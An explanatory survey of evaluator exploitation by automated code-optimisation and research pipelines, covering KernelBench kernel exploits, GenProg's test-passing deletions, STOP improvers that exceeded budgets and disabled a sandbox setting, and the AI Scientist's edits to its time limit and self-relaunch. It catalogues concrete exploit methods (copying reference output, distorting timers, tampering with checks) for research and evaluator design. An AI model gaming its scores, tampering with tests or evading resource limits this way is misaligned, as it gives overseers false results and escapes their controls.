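# How automated code-optimization and research pipelines have exploited their evaluators

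## How automated code search is scored and what counts as exploiting the score

Automated code search tries to improve programs by trial and error. A language model writes a new version of a program, and an ordinary program runs and scores it. The model then writes further versions based on those that scored best. Researchers use this method to speed up code for graphics processors, search for mathematical constructions and run machine-learning experiments.

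A run can produce thousands of versions, more than anyone will read, so the score replaces a person's judgement of whether each version does the job. If the scoring program has a flaw, a version can score well by exploiting it. Many researchers call this reward hacking. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An everyday example is a student who gets good marks by copying someone else's homework.

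### The search loop

A pipeline is a system that calls one or more language models many times and uses ordinary code to pass results between the calls. Each program it proposes is a candidate, and the program that tests and scores candidates is the evaluator. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve, a pipeline from Google DeepMind, shares with its open-source imitator OpenEvolve:

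1. Ordinary code picks one or more "parent" programs from a database, on the basis of their scores.
2. Ordinary code puts together a prompt with the parent's source code, a description of the problem and a request to improve on it.
3. A language model replies with an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and computes a score.
5. Ordinary code stores the program and its score in the database.

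The loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times, and only step 3 involves a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator in step 4 as a deterministic piece of code. The user usually supplies this code. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, the user also provides a plain-language problem statement and a simple starting program, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

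Selection means keeping the best-scoring candidates and building later ones from them. It can settle too early on one approach, so AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve keep separate populations, called "islands", and occasionally copy the top scorers between them.

Newer systems give the language model more to do. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve-style methods, where the model only proposes candidates inside a loop that people designed, with systems that let a coding agent run the search. A coding agent is a language model that can open files and run commands by itself. Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' pipeline, falls between the two. Ordinary code still picks the parent, but an agent then works in its own copy of the project, which contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code. An agent with this access can read the code that will score its work, and may be able to edit it.

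### How a GPU kernel gets its score

Many of the known cases involve kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Most machine-learning researchers never write kernels. They write in PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made ones. A faster kernel saves time and electricity wherever its operation runs. Kernels suit automated search because the slow PyTorch version already gives the right output, so the evaluator can compare a new kernel's output against it.

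The standard test is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 250 tasks in three levels. Each task consists of reference code in PyTorch and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. A candidate replaces the reference code and may use any programming language and any hardware-specific optimization. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, where a candidate can run faster by fusing several steps into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to slow memory. Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

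To score a candidate, the evaluator runs it and the reference on the same five sets of random inputs and checks that their outputs match within a tolerance. The tolerance is needed because computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The benchmark's announcement, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, gives an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01 each. If the two are combined in the usual way, a candidate's output may differ from a reference value of 5 by up to 0.06.

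The benchmark then runs each program three times to warm up and 100 more times to measure its speed. The speedup is the reference's average time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate that takes 1 millisecond where the reference takes 2 has a speedup of 2x. To rank language models, Ouyang and colleagues use fast_p, the share of tasks on which the candidate is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. In early 2025, the models they tested wrote correct programs that were faster than the reference (fast_1) on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 4% with one attempt per task to 37% with 100. These gains from repeated attempts are a large part of why people build pipelines around benchmarks like this.

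Testing five inputs cannot prove that two programs always agree. No general procedure can, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Ouyang and colleagues support their choice of five with a small experiment on 100 generated kernels, in which no kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. Fifty kernels passed every test, whether they were given five or 100. Nineteen gave wrong values on every test in both cases. The remaining 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape.

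That is decent evidence about ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about a candidate that fits the particular sort of input the test generates, because 100 draws from a narrow source are no more varied than five.

The tolerance can also let incorrect kernels pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an account of a later revision, reports that the AI evaluation organisation METR had dropped 43 tasks for reasons that included outputs no bigger than the tolerance. A kernel that returns only zeros can pass such a task.

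The same revision recommends checking a candidate's time against the minimum the hardware allows, which doesn't require knowing how the candidate might cheat. Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. In the number format of the lab's example, Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second. A real multiplication can't finish in under 0.138 milliseconds, so a candidate with a shorter time has skipped some of the work or kept some of it from being timed.

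### Four ways to beat an evaluator

Evaluator exploitation means getting a higher score through a flaw in the evaluator, without a matching gain on the task the designers intended. It comes in four main kinds, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose the task is to speed up a function that sorts a list of a million whole numbers, and the reference version takes 120 milliseconds. An honest candidate makes better use of memory and takes 100 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.2x. Four other candidates, one for each kind of exploitation, have measured times of 1.2 milliseconds, a speedup of 100x.

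| Kind | What the candidate does | Measured speedup | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Sorts the list with better use of memory | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| Tampering with the check | Replaces the comparison routine with one that always answers "equal", then returns the list unsorted | 100x | Wrong output |
| Copying the answer | Finds the list that the reference has just sorted, still in memory, and returns that | 100x | Nothing to return when no reference has run |
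| Distorting the measurement | Starts the sort in the background and returns at once, so the timer stops before the sort ends | 100x | 1.0x |
| Passing an incomplete test | Counts how often each number from 0 to 255 occurs, since the test lists contain no others, and writes the list out from the counts | 100x | Wrong output for any larger number |

The loop always keeps the 100x candidate because it compares only the scores. The exploiting program then goes into the next prompt as a parent, later candidates build on it, and the legitimate one drops out of use. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection until the rest of the search is close to meaningless. Islands slow this down, but the exploit can still spread because they copy top scorers to their neighbours.

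Real kernels have used much the same exploits as the toy ones. The *KernelBench v0.1* list of common exploits includes kernels that copy the answer. They compute nothing and pass because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference's result. The AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing pipeline from Sakana AI, got some of its scores this way. Other kernels on the list distort the measurement by doing their work in one of the GPU's job queues while the timer covers another.

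*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an incomplete test. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, but all the test inputs lay between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct for every number in that range, and the evaluator recorded a 374x speedup. Flipping the sign of the inputs exposes the error.

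Locking the evaluator prevents tampering, but a search can still exploit an incomplete test. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, yet Georgiev and colleagues still report a "cheating phenomenon". One source was that the evaluator could test a condition such as positivity only at separate points, although the condition was meant to hold everywhere.

Exploiting an incomplete test can be hard to distinguish from finding a good optimisation. Counting is an excellent way to sort if the lists really do contain only small numbers. KernelBench's designers fixed the shape of its inputs because they wanted kernels specialised to one shape. A few of its original tasks had constant answers. One pattern that METR flagged takes the mean of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1, so for n outputs the mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading the input is correct and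 faster, but it has nothing to do with what the benchmark was meant to measure. Whether a case counts as exploitation can therefore depend on what the designers wanted, which they may not have written down.

### The score as a proxy

The general problem goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975: a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal version. Call the score J₁ and the true value J₂. The pair is hackable if there are two options, a and b, such that

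J₁(a) < J₁(b) and J₂(a) > J₂(b).

The score ranks b above a, although a is actually better. In the paper, a and b are policies, rules by which an agent chooses its actions, but they could equally be candidate programs. If a is the honest sort and b is the background sort, their scores are 1.2 and 100, but their real speedups are 1.2 and 1.0.

Whether an incomplete score can be hacked depends on whether the things it leaves out can outweigh the things it includes. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns a reward for the attic alone, it will prefer cleaning the attic (true value 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). If it earns a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, it will never prefer a less valuable set of rooms to a more valuable one, even though the kitchen still earns no reward.

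They also prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward measures can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs exist. The Qwen Team (2026) go further in *The Verification Horizon* and call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, not that a search will find it. How quickly a pipeline finds one as it makes more attempts has to be measured by experiment.

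*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking differently, counting only cases where the optimised policy actually does worse than some base policy. If the reference program is the base, the background sort does not count as hacking, because it is exactly as fast as the reference. This definition makes sense for someone worried about harm, but it is too lenient for someone who wants to know whether a reported 100x speedup is real.

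### Three separate questions

A suspicious score raises three questions that are easy to run together.

A score can be badly wrong even when no candidate did anything improper, so checking it means measuring again with a better evaluator, not judging motives. When Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-5.5 on KernelBench, its average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of that drop was unrelated to shortcuts like the ReLU kernel. The old evaluator had run PyTorch without a standard setting that speeds up matrix multiplication, which made the candidates look faster by comparison. Correcting the PyTorch reference alone changed the result on 21.2% of problems, and adding hidden tests alone changed it on 11.6%.

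Exploitation can be defined by whether the pipeline had permission to change what it changed, but a forbidden change often does not inflate the score. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution is correct. Her tasks had defective tests that rejected valid answers, so an agent could break the rule and still get a score it deserved. In the Qwen Team's data on coding agents, an automated review flagged tampering with the evaluation code in about 8% of runs. Those runs passed 41% of the time, against 60% overall, perhaps because agents tamper on tasks they are already failing.

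A prompt can also be vague about what it permits. The KernelBench prompt gives a model "complete freedom to choose the set of operators you want to replace" and lets it leave others unchanged. *KernelBench v0.1*, however, lists calling PyTorch's own operations instead of writing a kernel as a form of reward hacking. The prompt does not specify when leaving operators unchanged becomes a failure to do the task.

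A search can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without any model aiming at the flaw. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit from 2002 that was supposed to produce its own oscillation but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Blind variation and selection found that solution without a language model. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes wrong solutions that pass because a test is weak from cases where an agent exploits leaked information, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking.

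The code is better evidence of whether a model targeted the test. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the exact shape used in the test, and otherwise ran a correct ReLU. It is hard to see why the model would include a correct method and skip it only for the test's shape unless it was writing for the test. Selection among samples cannot explain much either, since Zhang and colleagues drew only five per problem. In a long evolutionary run, it is harder to tell whether a model targeted the test, and the answer may differ between calls. One call can find a flaw by accident, and the next model to receive that program as a parent may refine the exploit simply because the prompt presents it as the best solution so far.

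## Program repair and self-improving programs before 2024

Automated searches exploited their evaluators well before language models could write useful code. An early and well-documented case is GenProg, a program-repair system that researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced in 2009. A user gives GenProg a program and a set of tests. The program passes most of the tests but fails at least one because of a bug. GenProg changes the program at random, runs the tests on each new version and makes further versions from those that pass the most tests, until one passes them all. AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop, but a language model writes the edits.

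### Repair by random edits

*Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes a variant that edits assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. The variant can copy an instruction to another place, delete one, swap two, or cross two programs by exchanging everything after a chosen point in each. It never writes a new instruction, and it concentrates its edits on the code that the failing test executes.

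A candidate's score is a weighted count of the tests it passes, usually with extra weight on those that expose the bug. In the experiments, a population had 40 candidates, a run lasted at most 10 generations, and a typical program had five tests of its normal behaviour and one of the bug. The procedure does not represent what the program is for or how the tests work.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes three cases in which GenProg got around its tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with text files of expected outputs. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the evaluator gave a perfect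 score to it and every other candidate in its population. A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time.

In these cases, three of the four kinds of exploitation appeared without a language model: an incomplete test, tampering with the check, and a distorted measurement.

In their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 assembly-code paper for the story of the deleted files, but that paper reports no such incident. The incident does appear in the slides of a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, where Weimer (2013) describes GenProg's fix as deleting the file of trusted output and printing nothing. The account is probably sound, because Schulte, Forrest and Weimer also co-authored the 2018 collection.

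Weimer also describes a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. None of the server's five tests needed POST to work, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. He advises people who write tests for repair systems to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass. For example, a program that prints nothing will pass a test that only searches the output for a forbidden phrase.

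### What became of the 55 repaired bugs

In 2012, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported GenProg's best-known result, which was that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from open-source software, including the interpreter for the PHP programming language and libtiff, a library for reading and writing images.

Three years later, a group at MIT checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every input in the original tests, and correct if it removes the bug. The group downloaded 414 GenProg patches and ran the patched programs. Only 110 of the patches were plausible, and these covered 18 bugs. For the other 37 bugs that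 GenProg had reportedly fixed, none of the patches passed the tests that GenProg was supposed to have used to accept them.

Five of the 414 patches were correct, and they covered two bugs. The group wrote a new test that exposed the fault in each plausible but wrong patch.

They found much the same in two related systems, RSRepair and AE. The table also includes Kali, a system they built for comparison.

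| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired in earlier work | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | none (new system) | 27 | 3 |

According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes by the developers to what the software did, so there was nothing to repair.

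Most of the drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the code that ran the tests. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which signals no error, and did not check the image. Of GenProg's 155 accepted libtiff patches, 137 produced wrong output on the test inputs.

PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a candidate patch could change the behaviour of the program that was testing it. The harness also discarded the lowest eight bits of the script's exit status and accepted the patch if the remaining bits were zero. They were zero when the interpreter crashed, so a patch that crashed PHP could pass every test. GenProg was reported to have fixed 28 PHP bugs, but only five of them had a plausible patch.

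Weimer had described this kind of mix-up in his keynote two years earlier, in which GenProg's fix was to "always segfault" (crash on a memory error). The GenProg team therefore knew that crashes could count as passes, but an outside group worked out how much of the published result was wrong. It could do this only because the GenProg researchers had released their patches and test code.

### Why deleting code passes the tests

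The 110 plausible patches passed their tests, but almost all of them were wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them amounted to a single deletion of functionality, either by removing one statement or block or by making a function return or the program exit early.

Deleting a buggy feature makes all the tests pass when one test triggers the bug and no other test uses the feature. In one libtiff case, a safety check against oversized numbers was rejecting input that it should have allowed. One test covered this error, but no test covered a real attack that the check should stop. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code. A human developer with the same tests would probably have seen what the check was for and corrected it.

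Kali is a baseline for judging how much the evolutionary search contributed. It can only remove a statement, force a branch to go one way or insert an early return. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the three systems it was compared with, so on these bugs GenProg's more elaborate search did no better than simply deleting code.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on each bug for which it had produced a wrong patch. It generated 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it generated none.

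This seems to conflict with the account by Lehman and colleagues, who write that in all their GenProg stories a better evaluator eventually led to properly debugged programs. Both accounts may be accurate, since they concern different bugs. A stricter evaluator can reject a bad repair, but the search still can't find a good one that lies outside its search space. A later repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches.

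### Exploitation without understanding

GenProg chose its edits at random from code already in the program, so it could not have understood the tests or intended to exploit them. It needed only random changes and a filter to exploit its evaluator, as did the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined all the patches that two program repair systems could produce. They typically found at most one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If 100 wrong patches and one correct patch pass the tests, a search that tries patches in random order and stops at the first pass will find the correct one in only one of 101 runs on average.

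Selection may have had very little effect in GenProg. Most of the 105 bugs had a single failing test, so the unrepaired program started one test short of a perfect score, and there was no partial credit to guide the search towards a repair. RSRepair, which searches at random without evolving anything, reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg. The rule for accepting a candidate was much more responsible for letting the bad patches through than the practice of building on the best ones.

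Over many generations, selection can produce behaviour that looks much more deliberate. In another story from the 2018 collection, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He finally had to track copying rates down each line of descent.

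Code can behave differently under test even if its author didn't intend it to. Inferring intent is much safer when few attempts came before the code, as with GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

The collection's organisers picked its 32 anecdotes, all about digital evolution, from 90 submissions. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), adds 26 more. In 16 of these, the scientists involved give new first-hand accounts. The sequel's main addition is its coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and of large models trained on internet data.

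Systems trained without evolution or reinforcement learning can also exploit their evaluators. Researchers trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, adjusting it step by step to reduce its error. They scored it partly on how well the final photograph matched the original. An ordinary map doesn't show that much detail, so CycleGAN learned to hide the detail in the map as a pattern too faint to see. This let it score well without learning the intended translation.

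Dharna and colleagues also separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment where the system earns it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the flaw was in the reward, which counted points for hitting targets. The trained player circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race, and scored about 20% above the human average. In a game of hide-and-seek, the goal was reasonable but the physics simulation had bugs, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls where the seekers couldn't use them. GenProg had both kinds of flaw, since the sorting test checked too little and the PHP harness failed to run the tests it had.

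The sequel argues that large pretrained models can make these failures worse. That may well be true, but neither collection provides a way to measure it, because both contain stories selected for being surprising, with no count of the runs in which nothing odd happened.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

By 2023 a language model could take over the editing. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to improve a program that improves other programs. STOP changed only the code that called GPT-4, not the model itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine later extended this approach to whole coding agents.

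STOP calls this code an improver. An improver I takes a utility function u, which scores solutions, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L).

The first improver was very simple. It asked GPT-4 for several better versions of s, scored each with u and returned the best. Since an improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code, provided that something can score improvers. STOP scores them by the quality of the solutions they produce. For a set D of tasks, each with its own utility and starting solution, the "meta-utility" of an improver is the average

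û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

If an improver produces solutions that score 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks, its meta-utility is 70%. In each round, the current improver receives û as the utility and its own code as the starting solution, and what it returns becomes the next improver:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label for whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the training labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings, and its utility is its average accuracy. Average scores on held-out puzzles rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

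Zelikman and colleagues initially computed accuracy as `np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test`, the number of predictions that match the true labels divided by the number of test strings. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. Python raised no error, and the reported accuracy was over 1000%.

The paper doesn't specify the shape, but a column of predictions where the formula expects a flat list would be enough. Say the true labels are 1, 0, 1, 0 and a program predicts 0, 1, 0, 1. With two flat lists, Python compares each prediction with its own label, and the accuracy is 0%. With a column, it compares every prediction with every label. Eight of the 16 comparisons match, and dividing by the four labels gives 200%. When half the labels are ones, a test of n strings gives a score of n/2 whatever the program predicts, so more than 20 strings give a score above 1000%.

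This is a distorted measurement, and it is easy to catch because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the same mistake had turned 60% into 90%, the inflated score might have gone into the results. It is unclear whether GPT-4 exploited the flaw deliberately. STOP's prompts include the essential parts of the utility's source code, so the formula may have been in the prompt, but returning an array of the wrong shape is also a common programming mistake. The loop would favour the inflated score in either case.

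The role of selection is easier to see in how STOP's improvers handled their budgets. The first improver's instructions limited how often it could call the model and the utility function. While these limits were unenforced, most of the early generated improvers kept to them. The ones that didn't scored better, so the loop selected them. GPT-4 also often left the limits out when it rewrote the code, supposedly to simplify it. The researchers then built the limits into the utility function, after which at least one candidate tried to create a new copy of the language-model object with a larger budget. In a separate experiment, a small share of the generated improvers turned off a sandbox setting meant to restrict their code.

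## The AI Scientist and its time limits

STOP's improvers gained from exceeding their budgets because extra calls to the model led to better solutions. The Tokyo company Sakana AI reported a similar problem with the AI Scientist, a research pipeline it announced in August 2024. When some experiments ran out of time, the language model tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

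News reports soon described this as an AI rewriting its own code to escape a restriction. They were wrong about which code the model changed, and the incident probably wasn't evaluator exploitation.

### From a template to a paper

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) set out to automate a whole machine-learning study, from the first idea to the finished paper, for less than $15 a paper. A person first supplies a template, a folder containing a small working experiment whose main file is `experiment.py`. One of the three templates trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. Another trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. The third is about grokking, where a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples.

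A language model then proposes ideas that the template could test. It rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers so it can drop ideas too close to published work.

For each remaining idea, the pipeline calls Aider, an open-source coding assistant that lets a language model edit files. The prompt describes the idea, gives the template's baseline results and allows up to five runs. Aider plans the runs and edits `experiment.py` for the first one. A separate program, the harness, then runs the edited file with the command `python experiment.py --out_dir=run_i`, where `i` is the run number.

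If the run finishes, Aider gets the results, takes notes and edits the file for the next run. If the run crashes or exceeds 7,200 seconds (two hours), Aider gets the error and can fix the code and retry up to four times. After the last run, Aider edits a plotting script and writes the paper section by section. A language model then reviews the paper.

In the experiment stage, the pipeline worked through a list in order and went back only when a run failed. It did not use the kind of selection that AlphaEvolve relies on.

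Lu and colleagues tried four language models with about 50 ideas each per template, and failures were common. Across the language-modelling and grokking templates, 209 of the 412 ideas got through the experiment stage.

### What went wrong

Lu and colleagues describe several incidents in a passage on safe code execution. In one run, the model added a system call to `experiment.py` that launched the same file again. The number of Python processes kept growing until someone intervened.

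Dharna and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the AI Scientist, identify the call as `os.system`, which normally returns only after the command it runs has finished. If the call came at the end of the script, each copy would have run its experiment, started the next copy and waited for it, so the copies would have piled up without any of them ever finishing.

In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network being trained, after every update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. Even a modest network can fill that much space, since saving a 100-megabyte file 10,000 times takes a terabyte.

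In more than one run, the experiment took too long and the model edited the code to extend the time limit instead of shortening the experiment. In the example Sakana published, the model raised the limit from two hours to four. The model also sometimes imported Python libraries that the researchers didn't recognise. The paper gives no count for any of these incidents, so their frequency is unknown.

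Some of the unplanned edits were useful. The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and The AI Scientist found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper. The pipeline depended on this sort of repair. It handled a missing folder and an expired time limit the same way, by sending Aider the error and asking for a fix.

### Which code the model edited

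Sakana AI publicised two of the incidents in a blog post under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". The post described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script" and included screenshots of the edits.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the post in *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024). The news forum Slashdot reposted the story under the same title and quoted a sentence saying the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". In a later copy of the article, the wording is "attempting to modify its own experiment code". Ars Technica seems to have corrected the sentence but kept the headline.

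The correction substantially changes what the model is said to have edited. "Its own code" suggests the program that runs the AI Scientist and sets its limits, but the model was instructed to edit the experiment code. Lu and colleagues had described this correctly in their paper, placing the relaunching call in "the experiment file".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most alarmed interpretation in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He saw the system's behavior as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as more computing power. The post lists the means sought here as more computing time, more storage and more copies of the system, all in order to write a paper. Mowshowitz still called it a harmless toy example and welcomed it as an early warning.

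In the comments, the user nostalgebraist compared the screenshots with Sakana's released code. The harness in that code is `perform_experiments.py`, which Aider cannot modify, but the screenshots show changes to `experiment.py`.

The edited timer also looks nothing like the one in the harness. It compares Python's clock with a variable called `og_t0`. The released templates use the same variable to record how long a run takes, but not to stop the run. nostalgebraist guesses that an earlier template had its own time limit, and that the model changed that one.

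If the harness enforced the two-hour limit, as it does in the released code, it would still have stopped the run after 7,200 seconds, whatever number the model changed in `experiment.py`. If the limit was in the template, the edit may well have worked, but the limit was then part of a file that Aider was supposed to change. The model did not rewrite the program that controlled it in either case.

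nostalgebraist points out a weakness in this reconstruction. The screenshots don't match anything in the experiment logs that Sakana released, and the timer apparently comes from an older version of the code. That version could have contained a comment telling the model not to change the timer. nostalgebraist opened a GitHub issue asking Sakana for clarification.

### What the prompt asked for

The prompt printed in the 2024 paper doesn't mention the time limit, let alone forbid changing it. It also doesn't explain that a separate program runs the experiments and stops them.

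The prompt may have caused the relaunch. It includes the words "after you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command and a requirement that the proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The researchers meant that the edited file had to work when the harness ran it with that command, but nostalgebraist thinks the model took this as an instruction to put the command into the code.

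The model's explanation in the screenshot fits that reading. It wrote that the change would start the next experiment automatically once the current one finished. That would be a sensible change for someone who has a list of experiments and doesn't know that something else will run them.

Each copy was another run of `experiment.py`, which trains a small network for a research project and contains neither the language model nor the rest of the pipeline. Mowshowitz's description of an AI creating new instances of itself therefore doesn't fit what happened.

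The model was equally open about the time limit. It wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and proposed either raising the limit or adding a way to handle timeouts. The checkpoints were plain waste, according to nostalgebraist, and it is hard to see how saving one at every step could have helped the model.

### Does the cause matter?

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the model to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by raising its timeout. Such engineers usually don't mean to deceive anyone, but think their task is to get the test to pass rather than to find out whether the code works. The commenter argued that a system that treats a human-made barrier as just another obstacle is misaligned whether or not it understands what it is doing. Lu and colleagues also write that bypassing the experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety.

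This argument is convincing for anyone running such a system. A two-hour limit protects a budget, and an overrun costs the same whether the model caused it deliberately or by mistake. Either way, the remedy is to enforce the limit somewhere the model can't edit. Lu and colleagues recommend running the pipeline in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

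The timer edit is much less convincing as evidence about what models are inclined to do. Nothing in the known prompt marked the timer as a restriction, and the researchers were glad when the model removed other obstacles, such as the missing folder. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly says that whether the edit is an example of instrumental convergence depends largely on how well the model understood what it was trying to do.

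A better test would be to repeat the run after adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the two-hour limit is fixed and that slow experiments must be made faster. If the model still raised the limit, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation. If it stopped doing so, the original edit would be better explained by the missing instruction than by a tendency of the model to evade limits.

### A resource limit and a score

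A resource limit caps the time, storage or computing power a candidate may use, while a score measures how good the result is. One clock can serve both purposes, so they are easy to confuse. KernelBench scores a kernel by its running time, so tampering with the timer changes the score directly. In the AI Scientist, the time limit only determined whether a run would produce a result and didn't measure the quality of the research.

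Suppose a new training method needs three hours and ends with an error of 1.45, against 1.47 for the baseline. A two-hour limit would stop the run before it produced a result, but a four-hour limit would let it finish, and the 1.45 would be a genuine result.

A result obtained by extending the time limit may mislead even if every measurement is accurate. If the baseline trained for only a few minutes, the extra training could account for the whole improvement, and the new method might be useless. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline had difficulty running fair comparisons that controlled for running time, number of parameters or amount of computation, and that this often led to wrong conclusions. An extended time limit could make that problem worse.

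Whether it did so here is unknown. Sakana says that the model "tried" or "attempted" to extend the limit, but reports no result from a run where it succeeded, so there is no inflated score to correct.

The model edited a file that it had instructions to edit, and no known rule protected the timer. It changed the limit on purpose, but its stated aim was to let the run finish. Selection can't explain the edit, because there were no competing versions to choose between. The model made the edit directly, just after receiving an error message.

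On this evidence, the incident was a failure to enforce a resource limit, not evaluator exploitation. Sakana's later pipelines, the AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine, produced much clearer cases of exploitation, in which the scores were wrong.

The 2024 paper contains a better example of exploitation, which the news stories left out. In the language-modelling template, the evaluator measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 4 for a model that always gives the correct next character a probability of one in four. Lu and colleagues report that a few of the pipeline's ideas "effectively cheat" by letting information about later text leak into the prediction. A network with access to the next character will predict it very well without learning much about language.

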